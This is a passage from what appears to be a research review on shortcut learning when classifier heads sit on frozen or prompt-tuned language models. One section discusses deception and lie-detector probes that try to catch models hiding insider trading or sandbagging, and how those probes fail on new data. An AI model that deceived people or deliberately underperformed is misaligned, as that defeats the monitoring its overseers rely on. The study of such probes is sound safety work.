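The Amazon and Jigsaw tests measure performance when a shortcut fails, whereas Lester and colleagues tested a change of domain. They trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it without further training on six question-answering datasets from other sources. They used only SQuAD performance to decide when to stop training. The scores are F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

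| Test data | Source of the texts | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | school textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | medical articles | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
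| DuoRC | film plots | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning lost almost no accuracy on SQuAD and did better on four of the six new datasets. It led by an average of 2.0 points across the six, but nearly all of that lead came from TextbookQA, and the average difference on the other five was −0.1 points. Lester and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning helps more when the new domain is further from the old one, and they point out that DROP, where it did worse, comes from Wikipedia like SQuAD. But prompt tuning also did worse on film plots, which are a new domain, and slightly better on RE, which comes from Wikipedia.

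They also tested transfer between two tasks, QQP and MRPC, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news articles.

| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | MRPC | accuracy | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 76.3 ± 0.1 |
| QQP | MRPC | F1 | 81.2 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
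| MRPC | QQP | accuracy | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |
| MRPC | QQP | F1 | 70.9 ± 1.2 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

When trained on Quora and tested on news, prompt tuning was 3.2 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. With the datasets swapped, each method scored higher on one of the two measures, and the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Lester and colleagues took the results as support for the view that full fine-tuning adjusts too many values and overfits the training task. This could be the reason, but they don't identify any cue that the fully fine-tuned model relied on and the prompt-tuned one ignored.

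Model size may also help explain why prompt tuning lost no accuracy on SQuAD. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning of T5 became more competitive with full fine-tuning as the model grew, but matched it only at 11 billion parameters. RoBERTa-base is about 90 times smaller, and its loss of 2.7 points on Jigsaw is consistent with this trend.

### Effective robustness

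A classifier that does better on its own domain usually does better elsewhere too. When two methods differ in both respects, it's therefore unclear how much of the difference on new data is due to robustness. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, deal with this by means of effective robustness, a measure from research on images. They plot the out-of-distribution score of many fully fine-tuned models against their in-distribution score and fit a trend. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that trend:

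$$\rho(f)=F_{\mathrm{out}}(f)-\beta\big(F_{\mathrm{in}}(f)\big)$$

$F_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the model's scores on familiar and new data, and $\beta$ gives the score on new data that the trend predicts for a fully fine-tuned model with the same $F_{\mathrm{in}}$. The trend is close to a straight line when each score $p$, written as a fraction, is replaced by its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

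Suppose that fully fine-tuned models with an F1 of 80 on familiar data typically reach 50 on new data, and those with 90 reach 60. A frozen model with scores of 80 and 56 has an effective robustness of +6. A fully fine-tuned model with scores of 90 and 60 has an effective robustness of zero, yet it is better on both kinds of data. The measure is useful for testing whether a method changes how models generalise, but it should not be the basis for choosing a classifier.

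Awadalla and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. All except those used without any training data had learned the task from SQuAD, and the test data came from 15 other datasets, including all six that Lester and colleagues had used. Some models kept the backbone frozen and trained only a few values, through prefix tuning, LoRA or one of two kinds of adapters (small trainable layers between the frozen ones). None of these methods was noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning, and all followed the same trend as it did.

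This doesn't directly contradict the 12.5 points on TextbookQA. The prompt-tuned and fully fine-tuned T5 scored almost the same on SQuAD, so the differences between them on new data are roughly differences in effective robustness. Apart from TextbookQA, those differences average about zero, and one unusual dataset would have little influence on an average over 15. Awadalla and colleagues also tested prefixes at every layer, not prompts at the input alone, and included only one training run per fine-tuned model. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that training only a prompt generally works better on new domains than full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato's results on sentiment data are consistent with this, since a linear head on frozen RoBERTa did worse than full fine-tuning on every new domain.

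In the question-answering study, Awadalla and colleagues found that "prompt fine-tuning" was more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, especially with few training examples. They use the term for updating the model's existing weights so that it writes out the answer as text. This method does not freeze the backbone or train prompt vectors, so the result is not evidence for prompt tuning. The ordinary fine-tuned models had a new output layer that marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Leaving out that layer seems to preserve some of the pretrained model's robustness. This fits the account of Kumar and colleagues, in which an untrained head triggers the distortion of the features.

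The models that stood out most clearly had no training on SQuAD. Some answered from the question and passage alone, and others also had a few solved examples in the input. Both groups lay well above the trend but scored lower on SQuAD. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model with examples in the input, and about the same on the other datasets. Large GPT models fine-tuned on 16 to 1,024 examples became less robust for their level of accuracy as the number of examples grew.

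Models given solved examples in the input and models with a trained prefix both keep the pretrained weights, but only those given solved examples were more robust. On new domains, how much a model learns from the task's data seems to matter more than whether its weights stay fixed. The same may be true of shortcuts. The frozen classifier on Amazon fitted its biased data less well than the fully fine-tuned one, and a fully fine-tuned model that stopped training at a biased accuracy of 89.5% might also have relied less on "book" and "movie". Chew and colleagues report only one fully fine-tuned model for each biased training set, so their results don't show whether such a model would match the frozen one's robust accuracy of 77.3%. There is less doubt about prompt tuning, which gained 39.6 points of robust accuracy while its biased accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of full fine-tuning.

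## Shortcuts that a classifier head reads from frozen features

Chew and colleagues' frozen RoBERTa classifier partly learned the Amazon shortcut, which contradicts premise 3. A classifier head can learn a shortcut from frozen features that encode the cue, even if nothing in pretraining linked the cue to the label.

The LessWrong study of feature strength, where the earlier example with Spanish code and English prose comes from, tests this case in isolation. The study trained classifiers on texts in which two features always coincided, then checked which one each classifier had learned.

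### Contests between two features

Each contest involves two features with two values each. In the example, the features are language (Spanish or English) and kind of text (code or prose). The training data contain only two of the four combinations.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, class X | test only |
| English | test only | training, class Y |

A classifier can get every training example right by detecting the language, detecting code, or mixing the two. The test combinations show which it does. If it puts Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y, it has learned the language. For a developer who wanted to detect code, the language would be a shortcut that no training example contradicts.

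The author compared 37 features. Some were marks that a program can insert, such as a planted word or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Others concerned style, such as formality or hedging, or content, such as false claims, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). For 663 of the 666 possible pairs, a passage could have both features, either one alone, or neither. The author trained on each of these pairs both ways round, for example on Spanish code against English prose and on English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages and another checked that they had the intended features. Both classes used the same pool of topics, so the topic could not reveal the class.

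Most of the contests used the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The author fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y to a neutral question that did not explain the two categories. The author compared this with linear probes on the frozen model's activations, the vectors computed inside its layers. The main probe averaged these vectors over all the tokens in a passage.

To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, the author averaged the classifier's log-odds in favour of $A$ over the two test combinations. The author then gave each feature a single strength $s$, chosen so that this score is roughly $s_A-s_B$. Chess ratings work similarly, since each player has one rating and the difference between two ratings is used to predict the result of a game.

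### Why a probe follows the larger feature

The author outlines a short calculation to explain what the averaged probe should do. Suppose a passage's average vector is a baseline $\mu$ plus one shift for each feature. The shift is $+a$ for Spanish and $-a$ for English, and $+b$ for code and $-b$ for prose. Spanish code then lies at $\mu+a+b$ on average, and English prose at $\mu-a-b$.

If training strongly penalises large weights, the probe's weights point roughly along the difference between the two class averages:

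$$w\ \propto\ (\mu+a+b)-(\mu-a-b)=2(a+b)$$

The factor 2 makes no difference to the decision. The boundary between the classes runs through $\mu$, halfway between the averages, so the score of Spanish prose, at $\mu+a-b$, is

$$(a+b)^{\top}(a-b)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$$

The cross terms cancel even if the two shifts point in similar directions. A positive score puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, so the probe classifies by language whenever $a$ is longer than $b$. English code gets the negative of this score.

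Suppose the language shift has length 3 and the code shift has length 1. Spanish prose then scores 9 − 1 = 8. If the shifts are at right angles, Spanish code, which the probe saw in training, scores 9 + 1 = 10. Spanish prose therefore scores nearly as high as the probe's own training examples, and a developer who wanted to detect code would see no sign of a problem in the scores.

Squaring makes the imbalance worse, because a feature that shifts the vector three times as far gets nine times the influence. The calculation does not depend on which feature the developer intended, and the backbone's weights never change. Kumar and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because it excludes training data in which the two features always coincide.

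The calculation also predicts that reversing the pairing will not change which feature a probe learns, since replacing $b$ with $-b$ leaves both squared lengths unchanged. The author found that reversal almost never changed this for probes but sometimes did for fully fine-tuned models. One fine-tuned model learned mood when trained on confident happy passages against hedged sad ones, but learned confidence when the author paired confidence with sadness instead.

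### Which features won

To test the strengths on new contests, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The prediction was right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with full fine-tuning. The length of the shift in the average activations predicted a feature's strength well for the probe but much less well for fine-tuning. The probe's ranking was almost the same in four other models of up to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

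Language and leetspeak, which affect a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. A probe for lying would therefore tend to learn almost any conspicuous difference in style that coincided with the lies in its training data. Moving the probe to another layer would not help much, because lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom at every layer. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness ranked higher, but the ranking was otherwise similar.

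A probe can still detect a weak feature easily when no other feature separates the classes. If the classes differ only along $b$, the probe's weight vector points along $b$, however short $b$ is. High accuracy on clean data therefore does not show that a probe would rely on the same feature when the data also contains a shortcut.

The author says that an AI system ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall story. The main worry is how the passages were produced. The appendix also gives two different feature counts for the comparison across models, 21 in one place and all 37 in another.

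The calculation gives some independent support for the rule that a probe follows the larger feature. It doesn't show which features are large in real texts, so the ranking of particular features is less certain than the rule.

### Naming the intended feature and making it more intense

A developer who knows which feature should count can try naming it in an instruction. The author put one before each passage, for example to classify it only by how many specific figures it contained. In the large majority of contests between features, fully fine-tuned classifiers relied more on the named feature, and this was usually true even when that feature had been losing. A few of the strongest features had less influence when named.

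The averaged probe's results barely changed, although the same instruction came before the passage in the frozen model's input. The instruction changed the model's answer but hardly changed its representation of the passage.

The author also made the losing features more intense. For lying, this meant making every sentence of a passage blatantly false. One passage claimed that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. When lying competed with emotional tone, the classifier still sorted this passage by its flat tone, at odds of about 270 to 1.

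Greater intensity moved fine-tuned models towards the feature by an average of 3.7 nats (units of log-odds) and probes by 0.22 nats, multiplying the odds by about 40 and 1.25 respectively. It changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests. Among fine-tuned models, it changed the winner in 58% of the near-ties, but not in contests with a clear winner.

Freezing the backbone thus removes two ways of correcting a classifier. But when two features were about equally strong, around 40% of full fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every text.

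Where a head reads the frozen model also matters. In the study, activation shifts at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the strengths under full fine-tuning, compared with 0.63 for shifts averaged over the passage. A head that reads that token may therefore rely on a different shortcut from one that reads the average, even with the same backbone. The study did not include prompt tuning, so it does not show whether trained prompts respond more like the fine-tuned models or the probes.

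### How counterexamples affect a probe

The most direct way to weaken a shortcut is to add counterexamples. The author added passages from the two missing feature combinations and labelled them by the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data.

The simple calculation would predict the opposite. Let $b$ be the intended feature, $a$ the shortcut and $f$ the share of counterexamples in each class. The class averages then differ in the direction $(1-2f)a+b$. If the shifts are at right angles, a new conflict passage at $\mu-a+b$ scores

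$$\lVert b\rVert^2-(1-2f)\lVert a\rVert^2$$

If $b$ has length 1 and $a$ has length 3, this is positive only if $f$ exceeds 4/9. Counterexamples would have to make up nearly half of the training data, and only their proportion would matter.

A probe moves away from the difference between class averages once some examples contradict it, because logistic regression gives the most weight to examples it gets wrong. The max-margin classifier is the other extreme, placing its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. In the same noise-free case, a single counterexample in each class would make it ignore the shortcut, however many ordinary examples there were. The author's result suggests that probes trained with counterexamples lie closer to this extreme.

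A harder test added only one of the two missing combinations to the training data, for example Spanish prose labelled as prose, and held out the other, English code. This moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. The classifier got the held-out combination right in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most of the failures involved features such as lying. When the shortcut was leetspeak, the extra examples made hardly any difference.

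### High-variance directions and whitening

Real datasets usually contain some counterexamples, and a head can still prefer the shortcut. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the usual penalty on large weights. They rewrite the penalty in terms of the directions along which the training vectors vary:

$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

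Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling all directions to the same variance. The penalty for the same amount of influence is nine times smaller along a direction with variance 9 than along one with variance 1. Training therefore favours high-variance directions, whether or not they represent the intended feature.

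Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the vectors before the head is trained, so that every direction has the same variance. It requires no knowledge of the shortcut. In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with an intended feature, a cue with five times the feature's scale and about 2,000 coordinates of noise. The cue agreed with the label in 90% of examples. The ordinary classifier relied heavily on the cue and used the noise to fit the examples where the cue was wrong. Such a classifier can fit all of those examples without learning the intended feature from them.

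Whitening largely corrected this. The paper's theorem gives the weights that a max-margin classifier approaches on whitened data as the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow. Under the simulation's settings, multiplying each weight by the size of its feature gives a contribution of about 0.97 from the intended feature and 0.02 from the cue. As the share of counterexamples falls towards zero, both contributions approach about 0.50. Whitening stops the size of a feature from determining how much the classifier relies on it, but it cannot make the classifier favour the intended feature over a cue that is equally clear and always coincides with it.

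On real data, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 13.5 points in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, an inference dataset where negation words are the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it to classify the sentences. They also fine-tuned the backbones on each task before training the heads. The case for whitening features from a purely pretrained language model is therefore still mostly theoretical.

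### A single word and a pervasive style

The probes in the feature-strength study learned shortcuts readily, yet freezing RoBERTa removed much of its reliance on the words "book" and "movie". This may be because averaging over a passage dilutes a single word but not a style that runs through the whole text, though neither study tested this.

Suppose the word "movie" in a 100-token review shifts its own token's vector by a length of 20, while a formal style shifts every token's vector by a length of 1. Averaging the token vectors shrinks the word's shift to 0.2 but leaves the style's at 1. Measured by squared length, the style then has 25 times the influence of the word. Full fine-tuning can avoid this dilution by changing the attention weights so that one token counts for much more.

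Some of the results fit this explanation. Planted words and strings were far stronger under full fine-tuning than their small effect on the average activations would suggest. The study also suggests that attention to local cues may be the reason.

However, attention carries information about a word to the vectors of other tokens, so the dilution is only partial. The standard RoBERTa classifier also reads the vector at the first position, which attention fills with a weighted mixture of the text, rather than a plain average. The difference might instead arise because the features in a contest coincided in every example, whereas "movie" and the negative label did not.

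If dilution matters, freezing should protect better against isolated names and words than against tone, language or formatting. One way to test this would be to train a classifier head on a frozen backbone twice with the same reviews, once with a planted word and once with a planted style.

### Deception probes and the choice of subspace

In real training data, features coincide without anyone planning it, so a developer may not know which cues the head has used. Tests on new data can at least show that a problem exists. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with the concept.

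Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined probes that detect deceptive answers from the frozen activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. They trained the probes on short role-playing scenarios with an opportunity to lie. In two of the test sets, the model acts as a trader. In one, it either reports its use of inside information honestly or hides it. In the other, it answers a direct question about the matter after having hidden it. In the third test set, sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

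AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on the trader's answers to the direct question, but only 0.706 on the trader's reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. Probes trained on the test domains within this space scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the frozen features did contain the needed information. The head failed because it had learned the wrong direction from role-playing data.

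They then searched for a better subspace. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test domain, while still fitting the probe's weights only to the role-playing data. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. Because this search uses labels from the test domain, it shows what is possible but is not a method for unseen data. To avoid using those labels, they had a language model describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and rate how likely it was to indicate deception elsewhere. The probe then used the 19 highest-rated components.

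| Test data | All features | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap on the trader's reports and 25% on sandbagging. The original probe's nine most heavily weighted components were all among the twelve with the highest variance. Of the 13 components that transferred best to the trader's reports, ten ranked below twentieth. This fits the preference for high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues describe, but Yoo and Skapars ranked components by weight multiplied by spread, which itself favours high-variance components.

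Judging by their descriptions, one heavily weighted component mainly reflected how forceful the language was, while one that transferred to two test sets contrasted denial and deflection with giving details. But another component that transferred to two test sets seemed to distinguish talk of medical leave from project updates. A plausible description is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a component will transfer. The experiment used only one model and 231 training answers.

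### Truth confused with obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) identified some of the shortcuts that such probes learn. They rebuilt linear probes from earlier work, including two published in 2025, and tested them on cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC here measures how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones.

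In one set of examples, the model gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones as a character such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe can score well on these examples by recognising the instructions that set up the character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character instructions. The score of a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" then fell from 0.901 to 0.328, well below chance.

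Another test asked for an arithmetic answer in square brackets and offered two replies, one with the right number in the wrong kind of brackets and one with a wrong number in the correct format. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rank the wrong number as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on other tests. The probe with by far the largest training set, almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.032. The extra data had not helped, presumably because they did not separate truth from obedience to instructions.

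A new linear probe scored 1.000 on all three tests of this kind, and 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character instructions. Its training data included questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely. These are counterexamples because the true answer disobeys the instruction and the false one follows it. The closest earlier probe, trained without such examples, scored 0.105 on the bracket test and 0.885 with shared character instructions.

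The perfect scores are not surprising, since the researchers designed the training data to separate the same concepts. The gain on the character answers is better evidence, though the new probe's training data also included a third topic. Together, the results show that the frozen model represented truth and obedience separately enough for a linear head to tell them apart when the training labels required the distinction. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* similarly uses retrained heads to measure what a representation contains.

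Matching the training pairs does not always remove a shortcut. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes deception data in which paired examples contain the same statement and differ only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe reads only the response tokens to keep it from classifying the instruction, but in a language model the vectors for those tokens also contain information about the preceding instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues tested an earlier probe trained on pairs of this kind, and its score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers followed the same instructions.

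More varied training data can help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs failed after trivial changes in style. When versions in four styles were added to the training data, the probes also worked on styles they had not seen. Even so, they detected whether the model had deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone.

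Probes for harmful requests have a related weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they did better than keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold chosen on one dataset also did not transfer to another, so a probe may need recalibration even when it still ranks texts well.

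### Proficiency scores on new corpora

A classifier head can pick up shortcuts from the way a dataset was put together, as research on grading language learners' writing shows. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) combined 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on text vectors from seven frozen embedding models to predict the writer's level on the European scale, which starts at A1 (beginner).

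Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises a prediction more the further it is from the true level. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average over all probes was 0.587 on new texts from the same corpora. When the researchers left a whole corpus out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379. (The means for the seven models in the paper's own table give an even lower average, about 0.36.)

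The corpora offer an obvious shortcut because their mixes of levels differ so much. Only two of the 806 texts in the Italian corpus are at level B2, while one of the English corpora has no A1 texts and only one A2 text. A head that recognises the language or the exam topic can therefore rule out several levels without judging the writing. This helps it classify new texts from the same corpora, but is useless or misleading on texts from a different corpus.

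Larger models did not do better on unseen corpora. The highest average there, 0.420, came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the two models with 8 billion scored 0.352 and 0.360. Nonlinear probes also lost much of their agreement, so the drop was not due to the head being linear.

Some of the loss may not come from shortcuts in the frozen features. A baseline using only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, about half as much as the probes. The corpora also assigned levels differently, some by averaging several raters and one by the student's course, so even a perfect judge of writing would disagree with some of the labels. But the probes beat the baseline by 0.141 on familiar corpora and by only 0.043 on unseen ones, so most of the frozen features' advantage over the three simple measures did not carry over.

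## Associations that the pretrained model already holds

In the cases so far, a classifier head learned a shortcut because its training data paired a cue with a label. Premise 3 can also fail because of what the backbone learned in pretraining. If comments that mention a certain group already resemble hostile comments in the frozen representation, a head trained to detect hostility will score comments that name the group as more hostile, even if the training data don't pair the name with the hostile label.

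### A readable cue and a prior association

In pretrained RoBERTa, the neighbours of "movie" were words like "film" and "music", which express no opinion. "Movie" is a readable cue, meaning one that a head can detect in the frozen vector but will use only if the training labels reward it. Chew and colleagues also list ten pretrained neighbours for "black". Most are ordinary words, many of them colours, but one is "racist", although RoBERTa had not yet been trained on any toxicity labels. This may be a prior association, a link that pretraining has already formed between a cue and the concept behind a label. One neighbour is weak evidence, though, and the two words may be close only because texts about racism use both.

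An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a frozen backbone represents each comment by two numbers, one for how hostile it sounds and one for whether it mentions a certain group. The first number is 1 for hostile comments and 0 for harmless ones. No training comment mentions the group, so the second number is always 0 in training, and a head that starts with zero weights never changes its weight on that number. Suppose the head learns a weight of 1 on hostility and flags scores above 0.5. The table shows the result when a harmless comment mentions the group.

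| What the mention adds to the two numbers | Score of the harmless comment | Can a linear head learn to correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), readable cue | 0, not flagged | no correction needed |
| (1.2, 2), prior association that is also readable | 1.2, flagged | yes |
| (1.2, 0), prior association only | 1.2, flagged | no |

In the second row, training on harmless comments that mention the group would give the head a weight of −0.6 on the second number, which cancels the added 1.2. In the third row, a mention has exactly the same effect as extra hostility. The harmless comment that mentions the group scores higher than a hostile comment that doesn't, so no linear head can classify both correctly without also flagging ordinary harmless comments.

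Deleting every training text that contains a readable cue stops the head from learning to use that cue. But if the pretrained model already associates the cue with a label, deletion leaves that association in place and removes the examples that might have corrected it.

### Why a model without task labels can still be biased

Chew and colleagues assume that a model that has not seen task labels is unlikely to hold a shortcut. This is plausible for a correlation that exists in only one dataset. For example, RoBERTa's pretraining text is unlikely to have linked "book" with praise and "movie" with blame as strictly as the filtered Amazon reviews did.

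Many real shortcuts hold beyond a single dataset. Comments that name certain groups are often abusive because people abuse those groups online, and much pretraining text also comes from the internet. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) make this point about occupations in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Stereotypes about which pronouns go with which jobs probably occur both in Wikipedia, which is part of the pretraining text, and in the online biographies that researchers use to train occupation classifiers.

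Chew and colleagues treat associations that the pretrained model already holds as outside the scope of their method, and recommend pretraining on richer and more diverse sources. Their accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem, because the researchers created the shortcuts by filtering and used words whose neighbours in the pretrained model were fairly neutral.

### Better pretrained models and smaller gaps

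Chew and colleagues found smaller robustness gaps with better pretrained models, but BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gaps to any one difference. RoBERTa, for instance, had larger and more varied pretraining data than BERT.

The gaps may also have shrunk because clearer features for opinions made the head rely less on "book" and "movie". That would be evidence about the quality of the features (premise 4), but it would not show whether a better model links fewer identity terms with hostility.

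Cohen-Wang (2023), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*, proposes a less hopeful rule of thumb. Pretraining helps when a model extrapolates poorly to new kinds of data, but not when the training data are biased. This rule and the smaller gaps could both hold if better features help against a biased dataset only when training does not overwrite them.

A better model can also hold stronger prior associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate and Slaughter, 2025) measured social associations in 131 versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. Versions with stronger bias often performed better on other tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Versions trained on data carefully filtered to improve performance also tended to be more biased. These findings may not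 apply to models trained only on text, but general quality may be a poor guide to the associations those models hold, too. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that popular models linked "nurse" with women and "CEO" with men, but for other occupations the strength and even the direction of the link varied between models.

### Fully fine-tuned text classifiers

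Steed and colleagues tested whether such associations reach a finished classifier by fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. They compared how often the classifier recognised, for example, surgeons whose biographies had used "she" and surgeons whose biographies had used "he". The second task was to detect toxicity in just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. There they looked for differences in errors between comments that mention different identity terms, from a list of 50.

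One study measured the pretrained associations with fill-in sentences, then tested three changes to the model before fine-tuning: removing the estimated bias from the word embeddings, adding random noise to them, and replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones. These changes hardly affected the fine-tuned classifiers. Even after the bias removal, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". The disparities of the networks without pretraining also correlated with those of ordinary RoBERTa, at 0.93 across occupations and 0.64 across identity terms.

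A regression attributed most of the remaining bias to the fine-tuning data. In the toxicity task, an increase of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negative sentiment towards a term was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the term was associated with a 6.3% higher rate.

When Steed and colleagues deleted all comments with identity terms from the training data, RoBERTa's disparities still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, while those of a network without pretraining had a correlation of only 0.09. Since the labels no longer contained direct information about the terms, pretraining is the likely source of the pattern. The network without pretraining was a poor toxicity classifier (67.4% accuracy, against 94.3% for RoBERTa), but it had reproduced much of the pattern when the terms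 were in its training data, so low accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Steed and colleagues also found that their model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suspect it would do so even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Training labels thus seem to outweigh a prior association when they contain information about the cue, and otherwise to leave it largely intact. These results come from full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. A head on a frozen backbone is trained on the same labels but can only reweight the backbone's features.

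Changing the pretrained model beforehand can still help if the change comes from training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with a bias-reducing objective, replaced its output layer, and then fine-tuned it on another task without that objective. It reports that the bias reduction carried over to the new task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite pretrained associations.

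### Frozen and partly frozen language models

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, kept all weights fixed and adapted four larger language models with written prompts. The models decided which of two people a pronoun refers to, for example a nurse or a surgeon. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often a model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They measured this first with plain text completion and then with instructions or solved examples in the prompt. The biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers used 20 to 100 examples and varied how stereotypical these were.

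A correlation shows that the pattern of bias stayed the same, but the size of the bias can still change. For Llama 3 8B, prompting with solved examples reduced the average bias from 27.7 to 5.6 points in sentences where grammar determines who the pronoun refers to, but it stayed at about 46 points in ambiguous sentences. The prior association therefore mattered most where the text did not determine the answer. Sivakumar and colleagues claim a correlation, not a causal effect, and they did not train continuous prompts. Continuous prompts can vary more freely than written ones, so training them on biased labels could strengthen an association as well as weaken it.

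*Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) plotted BERT's vectors for biographies without fine-tuning the model. Painters fell into two groups by gender, and so did accountants. The vectors clearly encode gender, but the plot doesn't show that BERT places women closer to one of the two occupations. A separate head trained on these frozen vectors might learn such a link from biased labels, as in the contests between features, but that shortcut would be new rather than inherited from the pretrained model.

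Methods such as adapters, which keep the original weights and train small additions, lie between freezing and full fine-tuning. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested adapters in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, though for summarization rather than classification. They replaced the name in a short biography with one typical of another country, so that a French athlete might be called Naoki Tsukahara. They counted how often the summary gave the nationality suggested by the name instead of the one stated in the text.

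| Origin of the inserted name | Wrong nationality, full fine-tuning | Wrong nationality, adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| All | 12.9% | 6.7% |

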